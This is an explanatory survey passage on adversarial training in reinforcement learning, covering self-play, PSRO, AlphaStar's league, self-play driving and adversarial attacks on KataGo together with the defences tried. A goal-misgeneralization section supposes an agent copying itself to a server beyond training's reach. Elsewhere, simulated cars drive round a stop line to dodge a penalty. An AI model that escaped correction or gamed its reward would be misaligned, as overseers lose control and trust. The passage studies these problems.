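In the closest extension of the mouse experiment, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) removed the inner walls and placed the cheese at random in up to 70% of levels. In a typical run with 60% random placement, the mouse first moved up or left with equal probability wherever the cheese was. It then headed for the corner, collecting the cheese if it lay on a shortest path, and only later went straight to the cheese. Their measure of the policy's complexity rose from about 28 to 126 to 329 over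 the three stages, which suggests that the mouse learned the proxy first because it is simpler. A developer who stopped training in the second stage would have had a corner-seeking mouse, even though the cheese was somewhere other than the corner in most training levels.

Elliott and colleagues explain these stages with a formula for an idealized Bayesian learner. After n episodes, the learner can favour a simpler policy over a better one if

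difference in complexity > (n / log n) × difference in regret

Regret here is an average over the training levels. If separating levels become ten times rarer, the corner-seeking policy's extra regret shrinks about tenfold, and the learner needs somewhat more than ten times as many episodes to abandon it. An adversary that makes those levels common would reduce the number of episodes needed. This account is only suggestive, because how the formula relates to ordinary neural network training remains an open problem. The experiments also used random levels without an adversary. Farrugia-Roberts worked on both studies, so the experiments are not an independent replication, and none was known as of early December 2026.

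### What the guarantee assumes

The theorems require a simulator that can produce levels exposing the proxy, but the developer doesn't need to know the proxy or which levels expose it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows that, in general, if the training environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that pursues the other goal elsewhere. An adversary can't resolve that ambiguity by rearranging levels on which both goals reward the same actions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that such cases may need a different approach, such as an agent that recognises an unfamiliar situation and asks an expert what to do.

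*More examples of goal misgeneralization* argues that continuing to train the agent during use makes little difference, even though the missing levels would eventually turn up. The agent still responds to each new situation using what it learned from earlier ones, and a single wrong action could put it beyond correction, for instance if it copied itself to a server that the training process doesn't reach.

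The reward also has to be correct on the separating levels. This is easy in the maze, since the program can check whether the mouse has reached the cheese. But if a developer had mistakenly rewarded reaching the corner, a corner-seeking mouse would have no regret, so the adversary would have nothing to find. Such mistakes are most likely in rare situations, because the designer probably never considered them.

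One possible response is to let the adversary vary the reward as well as the level. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) considers training when the developer is unsure how strongly the available reward correlates with the true one. For future work, it suggests minimizing the largest regret over the plausible values of that correlation, and cites Abdel Sadek and colleagues' study as a reason to expect robustness.

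### From mazes to language models

No test of the result on language-model agents was known by early December 2026 either, although developers already have some of the tools. *Frontier Learning* (2026) uses regret to search the settings of a program that generates reasoning problems, and trains a language model on the resulting problems. It also describes SPADE, in which one language model designs environments for another, aiming for a large gap between the second model's performance with and without privileged hints. Hints can show that a task is solvable even if the model has never solved it without them. ACCEL lacked this information in Keys and Chests. Both methods are meant to improve reasoning, not to find out which goal a model has learned.

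It may be harder to give language-model agents a correct reward than a level that exposes a wrongly learned goal. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that training on feedback may reward answers that look correct instead of completed tasks. A model that learned to produce such answers would get a high score from the same feedback, and therefore little regret, even on tasks it had not completed. Models that grade each step of an agent's reasoning can catch some errors earlier, but the evidence comes mainly from mathematics, where a grader can check each step separately. The review finds that this evidence does not show that such models can detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long series of actions.

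## Self-play and populations of opponents

Changing a level can't show how a learner copes with another driver or player who reacts to it. For that the adversary has to be an agent itself, and the cheapest one available is a copy of the learner. Self-play repeats a short loop:

1. Copy the current policy and let the learner play against the copy.
2. Update the policy so that moves that led to wins become more likely.
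3. Replace the copy with the updated policy and play again.

Suppose the learner leaves its left flank open in a battle game. Sooner or later the copy attacks there and wins, and the update makes that attack more common. The learner then keeps losing on the left, so it learns to defend there in later updates. Any exploit that one side finds becomes training data for the other. The opponent also improves at the learner's pace, which *TerraZero* (2026), a paper on simulated driving, describes as an automatic curriculum.

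### Exploitability and going in circles

Winning against a copy doesn't show that a policy is safe from other opponents. In a two-player zero-sum game, the exploitability of a policy π is

Exploitability(π) = (highest u(b, π) for any opponent b) − v

where u(b, π) is the opponent's average payoff against π and v is what the opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. In the earlier game with two doors, v is 0. A guard who always watches the left door has an exploitability of 1, and one who tosses a fair coin has an exploitability of 0.

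In rock-paper-scissors, self-play can fail to reduce exploitability. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. If the learner starts with rock and trains only against its latest version, it moves to paper, then scissors, then back to rock. Each version beats the one before it, so the training record looks like steady progress, but exploitability stays at 1.

Fictitious play breaks the circle by responding to the average of all past strategies. The table shows how it plays out when the first move is rock. When two responses are equally good, the player picks the one it didn't use in the previous round.

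| Round | Strategy added | Rock, paper, scissors so far | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Paper | 1, 1, 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Paper | 1, 2, 0 | 0.33 |
| 4 | Scissors | 1, 2, 1 | 0.25 |
| 6 | Scissors | 1, 2, 3 | 0.17 |
| 9 | Rock | 4, 2, 3 | 0.11 |

The average approaches the even mixture, but the newest strategy doesn't. In round 9 it is still "always rock", which any opponent can beat every time. To benefit from the convergence, a player has to draw one of the past strategies at random for each game.

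In fictitious self-play with neural networks, the developer saves copies of the policy during training, and the learner plays against all of them equally often. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues note in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that the mixture of saved policies converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games.

### Policy-space response oracles

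Playing every past version equally often wastes games on versions that no longer pose a threat. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a more general method called policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which calculates how often to play each one:

1. Play each side's saved policies against the other side's and record the average payoffs in a table.
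2. Treat the table as a small game and compute a mixture of saved policies for each side, such as the equilibrium.
3. For each side, train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from the other side's mixture.
4. Add the new policies to the saved ones, fill in the missing payoffs and repeat.

Suppose both sides of rock-paper-scissors start with only rock. The table has one cell, and the best response is paper. With rock and paper available, the equilibrium of the small game is to always play paper, so the next response is scissors. The table is then complete:

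| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| **Paper** | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors is an even mixture of the three strategies. No new policy can gain anything against that mixture, so Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO) can stop once it reaches it. Rock-paper-scissors is the worst case for PSRO because the equilibrium uses every strategy in the game, so the algorithm has to add all of them to its population. In many games, a few policies are enough.

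Other choices in step 2 reproduce the older methods. Putting all the weight on the newest saved policy gives the circular training described above, and weighting all saved policies equally gives fictitious play. With equilibrium weights, the learner never plays against policies that the equilibrium leaves out, and it may forget how to handle them. Lanctot and colleagues therefore give every saved policy a minimum probability. If a tenth of the games are split evenly among ten saved policies, the learner meets each one in at least 1% of games.

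Filling the table takes more computation as it grows. With 20 policies per side, two sides have 400 pairings and three sides have 8,000 combinations. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies playing these games as the part of the method that takes the most computation.

### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, trained in a league of opponents with different roles. StarCraft has many cycles of strategies that beat one another, as in rock-paper-scissors. A game also involves thousands of actions, so an agent exploring at random would hardly ever discover a new strategy that works. Vinyals and colleagues therefore started every agent from a network trained to imitate human players on 971,000 recorded games. They then trained 12 agents for 44 days and regularly added frozen copies to the league, which eventually held almost 900 players.

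| Role | Agents | Opponents | After adding a copy to the league |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | Current main agents (35% of games), all past players (50%), and past exploiters or old versions it can no longer beat (15%) | Continues training |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents, or their earlier versions if it rarely wins | Restarts from the imitation network |
| League exploiter | 6 | All past players | Has a 25% chance of restarting |

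A main exploiter looks for weaknesses in the three main agents. Once it beats all of them in more than 70% of games, or runs out of time, a frozen copy of it joins the league and the main agents have to learn to beat it. League exploiters look for strategies that no player in the league can beat. It doesn't matter if an exploiter is easy to beat, because only the main agents are meant for use.

Main agents meet past players with probability proportional to (1 − x)^p, where x is the agent's win rate against that player and a larger p concentrates games on the hardest ones. If p is 2 and an agent wins 90%, 50% and 10% of its games against three past players, it meets them in about 1%, 23% and 76% of these games. Under equal weights, a strategy that only one of 900 players uses would come up in about 0.1% of games, so ignoring it would barely affect the agent's average win rate. Main exploiters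 that are losing badly use x(1 − x) instead, the same formula as learnability, which favours opponents near their own level.

Vinyals and colleagues compared ways of choosing opponents in a smaller experiment that used one map, one type of match and only main agents. Elo is the rating system used in chess. The last column gives the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

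| Opponents in training | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | About 70% |
| Past versions, hardest most often | 1,273 | About 70% |
| Half latest, half hardest past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

The agent trained with plain self-play learned quickly but lost the ability to beat some of its earlier versions. Its rating was nearly as high as the mixed method's, so the rating alone would not have revealed the problem.

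Adding main exploiters to the mixed method raised the rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. A measure of how well the whole league resists exploitation rose from 6% to 35% and then to 62%. This is good evidence that dedicated exploiters find weaknesses that self-play misses, although the experiment covered only a small part of the game.

The full AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players on the game's public server. It played under anonymous accounts, so opponents couldn't study it and prepare for a rematch. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games do not directly measure how easily someone could exploit it through repeated play.

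The AlphaStar paper also reports that the main exploiters did worse as training went on, which suggests that the main agents became more robust. But exploiters can also do worse because they have too little time to catch up. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt to rebuild the league with less computing power. Training the exploiters for as many steps as in AlphaStar took more than ten days per round, and with fewer steps they were too weak to catch the main agent.

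### Adversaries that push the learner

An adversary can also represent the differences between a simulator and the physical world. Pinto and colleagues treated errors in the simulator as unexpected forces and trained simulated robots against an adversary that pushed them. For example, a floor with more friction than the simulator assumes acts like an extra force on a robot's feet. A robot that can withstand the adversary's pushes may therefore also cope with an unfamiliar floor.

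The limit on the adversary's force determines how pessimistic the training is. With a limit of zero, the training is ordinary reinforcement learning. Raising the limit concentrates training on a smaller, worse share of outcomes, but setting it too high makes learning unstable.

The adversary learned to choose the direction of its pushes, as well as to push hard. In one task, a cart had to keep a pole balanced. When the cart was moving fast, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up further and risk leaving the track. A push the other way would have been easier to handle, because the cart could have slowed to steady the pole.

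With no adversary present, the best two-legged walker trained this way scored 5,854, against 5,418 with ordinary training, and the best simulated cheetah scored 5,444 against 5,093. The other three robots scored about the same either way. The adversarially trained robots also did better when their mass or the friction changed, and when Pinto and colleagues trained a new adversary against the frozen policies. However, the new adversary was similar to those in training, so this test could not measure how the robots would respond to a different kind of attack.

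Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, argue that training against a single adversary can leave the learner exploitable. In their example, a robot walks east while an adversary supplies wind from the north or south. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north and may fall over when the wind stops or comes from the south. With several adversaries, another adversary can exploit a robot that leans against one wind, so the robot has to learn to walk carefully in any wind.

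The adversaries altered the robot's motor commands by up to a quarter of the normal maximum. In each episode, the program picked one adversary at random from the population. To test for overfitting, the researchers paired each robot with adversaries from other training runs. Robots trained against one adversary did well against their own but very badly against the others, while robots trained against three held up in both cases.

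They also tested the robots under eight unfamiliar combinations of friction. The table shows average rewards, with a final column for robots trained on random values of friction and mass.

| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Random friction and mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

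The population made a large difference for the hopper, a modest one for the half-cheetah and almost none for the ant. Random values did best on two of the robots but badly on the half-cheetah, where the policy became good at low friction but sacrificed performance in all other conditions. Adding adversaries did not always help, and the hopper's results peaked at about three, possibly because total training was fixed and each extra adversary left less practice for the others. Vinitsky and colleagues say they have no compelling theory of why populations help.

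Swapping adversaries between runs gives a robot an easier test than a real attack would, because the substitute adversary has not trained against that robot. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) trained new adversaries against the finished policy. They first trained agents by self-play for 25 million steps in Laser Tag, a two-player game on a grid. A new adversary needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to start beating these agents, although some agents were much harder to attack than others.

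They then trained agents against populations of 20 to 80 opponents. Attackers generally needed more steps to beat these agents, and larger populations delayed them longer. But each opponent trained for as long as the learner, so a population of 80 took 81 times as much training as the learner alone, or about 2 billion steps in total. In the second game, more than two opponents brought no significant improvement.

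The results also show why a failed attack is hard to interpret. In Laser Tag, the attackers' average performance against the self-play agents got worse after 20 million steps, which suggests that the attackers' training was unstable. Unstable training can make an attack fail even when the agent has a weakness.

### Choosing the opponent and the level together

An opponent may be dangerous only in certain places. *MAESTRO* (2023) extends environment design to two-player zero-sum games by choosing the opponent and the level as a pair. Suppose the learner's regret is as follows:

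| | Open arena | Arena with walls |
|---|---|---|
| **Opponent A** | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| **Opponent B** | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Opponent A causes more regret on average than opponent B (0.55 versus 0.5), and the arena with walls causes more than the one without (0.7 versus 0.35). Choosing the opponent and arena separately would therefore pair A with the walls, which gives a regret of 0.5, and miss the learner's worst weakness, against B among the walls. Samvelyan, who includes the method in his thesis, shows that such mismatches occur in Laser Tag and a car-racing game.

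MAESTRO keeps a population of past opponents and a separate store of levels for each one. It generates a new level, measures the learner's regret there against a particular opponent, and adds the level to that opponent's store if the regret is high. During training, the Laser Tag arenas gained more walls and the racetracks gained more sharp turns. The learners outperformed those from several other methods in both games. At equilibrium, MAESTRO has the same kind of minimax-regret guarantee as single-agent environment design, but in both cases training may never reach equilibrium.

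### Self-play on the road

The largest self-play driving experiment used copies of one network to control every road user, with no separate adversary. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained the policy at Apple on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving. Their simulator, GIGAFLOW, puts up to 150 cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians on a map.

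To make the copies behave differently, the simulator gives each one its own reward weights for reaching its goal, avoiding collisions, obeying traffic lights and so on. Some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. Each agent receives only its own weights, so it has to handle unpredictable behaviour from the others. Most driving is uneventful, so the program discards up to 80% of the experience, keeping moments when the chosen action turned out clearly better or worse than expected.

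The policy beat the best specialised systems on three standard driving benchmarks without training on their data. On the largest benchmark, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenarios based on recorded traffic. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed every collision and judged that the policy was at fault in five and could have avoided them. In most of the rest, another simulated car drove into the policy's car or the scenario began with a collision already under way.

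In a separate long-run test, the cars averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. The researchers had reduced the random noise in the cars' movements, let the policy act more often and set every driver to put safety first, so this figure is for traffic made up of cautious copies of the same policy. The benchmark scenarios were each under 100 metres long, so the five avoidable collisions happened within about 4,400 km. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the benchmark included difficult turns, merges and badly behaved traffic, but a developer could not have used the long-run rate to predict the benchmark rate. The researchers also note that they worked entirely in simulation and largely left out road perception.

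Self-play in traffic is also less adversarial than in a board game. Nobody earns a reward for causing a crash, so the learner meets careless drivers but not attackers. The careless drivers still expose it to some danger. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to reproduce the approach on a map of Tartu in Estonia, using networks about a tenth the size. Drivers with a very low penalty for collisions were involved in 49% of crashes, though they would appear in only 19% of randomly chosen pairs of drivers.

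Their policies did worse than GIGAFLOW's on the benchmarks, and more self-play might not fix some of the failures. The simulator penalized cars for crossing a stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. Some cars avoided the penalty by driving round the line in the oncoming lane. Training opponents with the same mistaken reward gives them no incentive to expose this flaw.

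Copies can also settle on conventions that people don't share. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one approaching from a side road with a stop line. The cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the encounters. Hiding the stop lines changed who gave way in only one encounter. Self-play gives the learner no reason to change conventions that work among copies, but a human driver on the main road would expect to go first. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, describe such habits as effective but "alien" and propose adding a small amount of human driving data.

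Self-play doesn't always improve on training in simpler traffic either. *DriveZero* (2026) compared training a policy to drive one car among other simulated vehicles with self-play, in which the policy also drove up to ten of those vehicles. Self-play gave no consistent advantage across six tests, even with twice as many training updates.

### What the guarantees require

The convergence results for fictitious self-play and PSRO mainly concern two-player zero-sum games. According to *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019), PSRO's guarantees do not hold outside that setting. Traffic involves many players and is not zero-sum, since everyone in a crash loses, so only experiments support GIGAFLOW's results.

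Fictitious self-play also requires training to approach a true best response, which reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee. Czempin and Gleave point out that training can get stuck at a policy that no small change improves, or that the network may be unable to represent the best response. If a policy can be beaten only by a precise sequence of a thousand moves, and training never finds that sequence, the policy appears to have an exploitability of zero. A trained opponent's results therefore give a lower bound on a policy's exploitability, but they can't prove that the policy is safe.

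According to *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022), PSRO still converges in two-player zero-sum games when its responses are imperfect, as long as each side keeps adding new policies. But a large network can represent far more policies than any developer could add, and even AlphaStar's 900 players are a tiny sample of them.

Also, the guarantee applies to a mixture of policies, whereas developers usually release a single network. That network can randomize its moves, but the theorem doesn't imply that the latest version has learned the right probabilities. Training against equilibrium opponents can also leave it unprepared for positions that none of them would reach, and an attacker can steer the game into those positions.

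Two-player board games come closest to meeting these requirements, because their rules are exact and one side's win is the other's loss. Self-play should therefore be most likely to remove weaknesses in a game like Go, where the program KataGo used it to reach superhuman strength.

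## What self-play missed in the game of Go

Experiments with simulated robots had already given some reason to doubt this. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, attacked agents that other researchers had trained by self-play for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line while a second humanoid tries to block it. The best normal blocker, also trained by self-play, won 47% of games. The attackers' blocker won 86%. It never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

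Gleave and colleagues froze the runner, trained this blocker by having it play against the runner repeatedly, and rewarded it only for winning. A frozen runner is effectively part of the blocker's environment, so an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can learn to beat it. Later papers call this method victim-play. Training the blocker took 20 million steps, less than 3% of the runner's own training, and about eight hours on four processor cores.

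The result is an adversarial policy, which wins by making its opponent play badly. Gleave and colleagues confirmed this by hiding the blocker's position from the runner. The blinded runner did worse against the normal blocker, losing 78% of games, but won 99% against the adversarial one, so the strange poses had been confusing the runner when it could see them. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain this, because blockers that lay limp or moved at random won less than 1% of games.

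The attack was less reliable in other games. In sumo wrestling, where a fall means defeat, the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than normal opponents did.

Retraining the runner against its adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. When Gleave and colleagues trained a new adversary against the retrained runner, it won at least as often as the first one had. The new adversary had to trip the runner to win, though, which they took as a sign that retraining had removed some of the runner's confusion.

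One objection to these results is that the victims played below human level, so more training might have removed their weaknesses. KataGo was a much harder test.

### The attack on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe because the opponent can't fill both at once. The game ends when both players pass, and the player who controls more of the board wins.

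KataGo's neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who will win. A tree search then plays out those moves and uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits per move, and each visit extends the search by roughly one position.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked the strongest KataGo network available at the time. Their attacker could query the network on any position but couldn't see its weights, and it had to play by the normal rules. They adapted KataGo's own training method in three ways:

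- **Victim-play.** The attacker played against a frozen KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
- **Modelling the victim.** In self-play, the search uses one network to predict both sides' moves. The attacker's search instead asked KataGo's network how KataGo would reply. To save computing time, it usually ignored the extra search that KataGo would do before moving.
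- **A curriculum.** An untrained attacker almost never beats a strong program, so it has few wins to learn from. Training began against an early version of KataGo with no search. Each time the attacker won often enough, it moved on to a later version or one with more search.

The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and was trained with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo. It secured a small corner and left stones scattered through KataGo's much larger territory. KataGo then passed, and the attacker ended the game by passing too. Under the computer scoring rules that KataGo had trained on, an area doesn't count as territory while it still contains enemy stones, so KataGo lost.

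This is a narrow failure. Human players would normally agree to remove such hopeless stones before counting, and even a little search helped KataGo avoid the mistake. With eight visits, it lost only 15% of games, but it lost 88% when the attacker simulated KataGo's search in full.

Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while it still had legal moves outside its own secure territory. The first attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. The researchers repeated the attack on this version and found a much more serious weakness.

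The second attacker lets KataGo form a large ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, which decides the game. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group first, but its network rates the ring as safe. In a typical loss, the network estimates KataGo's chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often changes only one move before the capture.

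This cyclic attack also worked against the original KataGo, without the rule about passing:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer, so extra search is not a practical defence. The attacker used 600 visits throughout, and its training took about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's.

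The attacker loses to amateurs but beats KataGo, which beats professionals. This shows that the attacker found a specific weakness in KataGo rather than simply becoming a stronger player.

People can also learn the attack. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat virtually any opponent. Others have since used cyclic attacks against several other leading Go programs. The automated attacker, trained only against KataGo, did much worse against other programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

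### Three attempts at a defence

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways to fix the problem. Go seemed like a favourable place to try because KataGo is far stronger than any person, an attacker can make only legal moves, and a novice can learn to avoid the cyclic attack after a short explanation.

Researchers wanted a Go program that would not lose through mistakes a person would avoid, and that nobody could beat using little training compute. Testing the second standard requires measuring how much compute the attacker used for training. Anyone with as much compute as KataGo's training used could train an equally strong program and win half of their games against it. A win rate is therefore evidence of a special weakness mainly when the attacker trained with much less compute.

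The table shows the main results. Each attacker's cost includes the training of any earlier attacker it started from.

| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training cost, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions in training, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
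| Attack positions in training, May 2024 | Larger cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| | Larger cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| | New attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| | New attacker | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

#### Adding attack positions to training

KataGo's developer, David Wu, began using the first defence in December 2022, starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions with a cyclic attack already under way. The share later rose to a few tenths of a per cent as Go players contributed other examples.

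This worked against the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network using 32 visits. But Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the newer networks, and it won 47% of games when its opponent used 4,096 visits. The retraining took 1,155 GPU-days (days of computing on one V100 graphics processor).

Tseng and colleagues attacked two later networks that had received more than twice as much of this defensive training. Against the December 2023 network, one of their attackers found a new strategy, which they call the gift attack. KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones. It would then capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and the attacker uses the delay to rescue a group that had seemed lost. KataGo's network receives as input which moves this rule forbids, and the gift would not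 have helped KataGo even without the rule.

Training for this attack also exposed a flaw in the experiment. The researchers stopped very long games at a move limit and scored the board as it stood, and the attacker learned to prolong 59% of games to that limit. Some of its wins may have come from positions it would have lost if play had continued. Counting games that reached the limit as losses reduced their share to 22%, and a harsher penalty reduced it to zero. A high win rate during training can therefore come from a fault in the test rather than a weakness in the victim.

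In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and a new cyclic attack to KataGo's training. By May, the gift attacker's win rate at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to 0%, measured over 200 games, and the cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which built larger, more elongated rings and won 56% of games even at 65,536 visits.

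The extra defensive training didn't increase the compute needed for the next attack. Retraining an existing attacker to beat the May network took 293 GPU-days, compared with 1,098 for the December network. The researchers suspect the earlier attacker needed more compute because of its longer curriculum and an unlucky choice of ring shape, not because the December network was harder to beat.

#### Nine rounds of attack and defence

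For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training a defender and training an attacker, much as Pinto and colleagues had done with robots. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself.

Each defender quickly learned to win more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the attacker it trained on. It also beat the attackers from earlier rounds. But the next attacker could still beat it, and the attacker from the ninth round beat the final defender in 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

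The ninth attacker beat the defenders from rounds five, six and eight even when they used a lot of search. The attackers in those rounds had done relatively badly, probably because they got stuck during training, and this had made the defenders look more robust than they were.

The repeated rounds also seem to have somewhat weakened the program's ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the original KataGo network beat the final defender in 66% of games.

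Tseng and colleagues also ran a fresh-adversary test on the final defender, training a new attacker against a frozen copy of it. They started from an early version of Wang and colleagues' attacker that could beat KataGo with minimal search but had not yet discovered the cyclic attack. The new attacker had no access to the defenders from earlier rounds.

The new attacker still learned a cyclic attack, though its rings had a different style. At 512 visits, well above the level needed for superhuman play, it beat the defender in 81% of games after training with less than 5% of the defender's compute. But at 4,096 visits it won only 4%, and further training didn't help. The original attack on undefended KataGo had carried over quickly to higher levels of search, so the nine rounds gave some protection against a new attack.

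Even a 4% win rate could be serious outside a board game. An attacker who can try repeatedly, with a 4% chance each time, has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 17 attempts.

The test is also limited because the new attacker had some training at the start and used the same training algorithm as all the others. A different kind of search might find weaknesses that these attackers all missed.

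#### A different kind of network

The third defence tested whether the network's design caused the vulnerability. KataGo and the other vulnerable programs used convolutional networks, in which each layer mainly combines information from nearby points. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method might fail on large rings. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly.

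Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer from scratch by self-play. With 32,768 visits it played at about the level of top human players, and it won two of three games against professionals. After they retrained the original cyclic attacker against it, the transformer lost 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

Fully training the attacker took more than four times as much computing power as training the transformer, and the retraining alone took roughly 70% as much, so this result is weak evidence that the transformer could be beaten with little computing power. It is better evidence about the network design, because even the original attacker, which had never played against the transformer, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. That attacker loses to human amateurs, so it could hardly have won those games through ordinary skill. The experiment does not show whether a much deeper transformer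 would do better.

### Why the weakness kept returning

Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause. A program that plays only against itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots. If both sides wrongly judge a ring to be safe, neither has a reason to attack it, so the mistake rarely loses either side a game. Tseng and colleagues suggest that population-based methods, such as PSRO, might discover cyclic attacks and train the program to resist them, but they did not test this.

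Too little exploration can explain how the weakness arose, but not why it persisted after training included many cyclic positions. KataGo still misjudged new rings after training on ones that were in danger, so the defences must also have generalized poorly.

In *David Wu on Building KataGo*, an interview Go Magic published in March 2026, Wu gives an example of what self-play can miss. Players can usually tell whether an eye is real by looking at the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent controls two or more of them, the eye is normally false and won't protect the group. This rule can fail when the group forms a loop, because two eyes that look false may still keep it alive. Loops are rare in ordinary games, so a network can learn a rule that works nearly everywhere else and misapply it to loops.

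People also find these shapes confusing at first, but Wu says they can usually learn the idea from a few examples. Networks seem to need examples of many variations. The attackers' rings differed in size, location and the stones inside them. These differences hardly changed how difficult the attacks were for a person to stop, but they were enough to defeat a network that had trained on earlier versions.

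Another possibility is that the defenders saw too few attacks. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders. All the attackers used some form of ring, and once an attacker wins with one trick, training does little to push it toward another. Tseng and colleagues suggest developing attack methods that need less computing power and could supply many more varied examples. Learning to stop any one attack takes relatively little computing power, so training against a large enough collection might protect the program completely.

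Wu's account gives a reason to doubt this. Rings can differ in their kinds of eyes, the amount of space around them and their fights with neighbouring groups, and these features combine in an enormous number of ways. Even a very large collection could leave out a combination that the network misjudges.

The experiments don't show how much of the problem comes from poor generalization and how much from training on too few attacks. The two are closely related because a network that generalized better would need fewer examples. A study with hundreds of varied attackers that each take little compute to train could help by showing whether new attacks get steadily harder to find or stay easy.

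One commenter discussing *Beyond the Board*, an article about the study, suggested that some attacks might work by delaying the damage until it is too many moves ahead for KataGo's search to find. This fits the gift attack and the new attacker in the nine-round experiment, which both became much less effective with more search. The explanation is less convincing for the cyclic attacks that won most of their games at 65,536 or even ten million visits.

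The defences made KataGo harder to beat. The retrained programs nearly always defeated the attackers they had trained on, and Wang and colleagues needed more computing power for each gain in win rate against a defended network than against an undefended one. Search also helped defended KataGo more. The December 2023 network lost 27% of games at 65,536 visits, whereas undefended KataGo lost 72% with about 150 times as much search. The attacker in the December tests built almost the same shape inside its ring in every game, perhaps because fewer variations still worked.

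### KataGo in 2026

In the March 2026 interview, Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. He credits the added training examples but considers the underlying problem "unsolved" because nobody knows how to make a network reliably robust to such positions.

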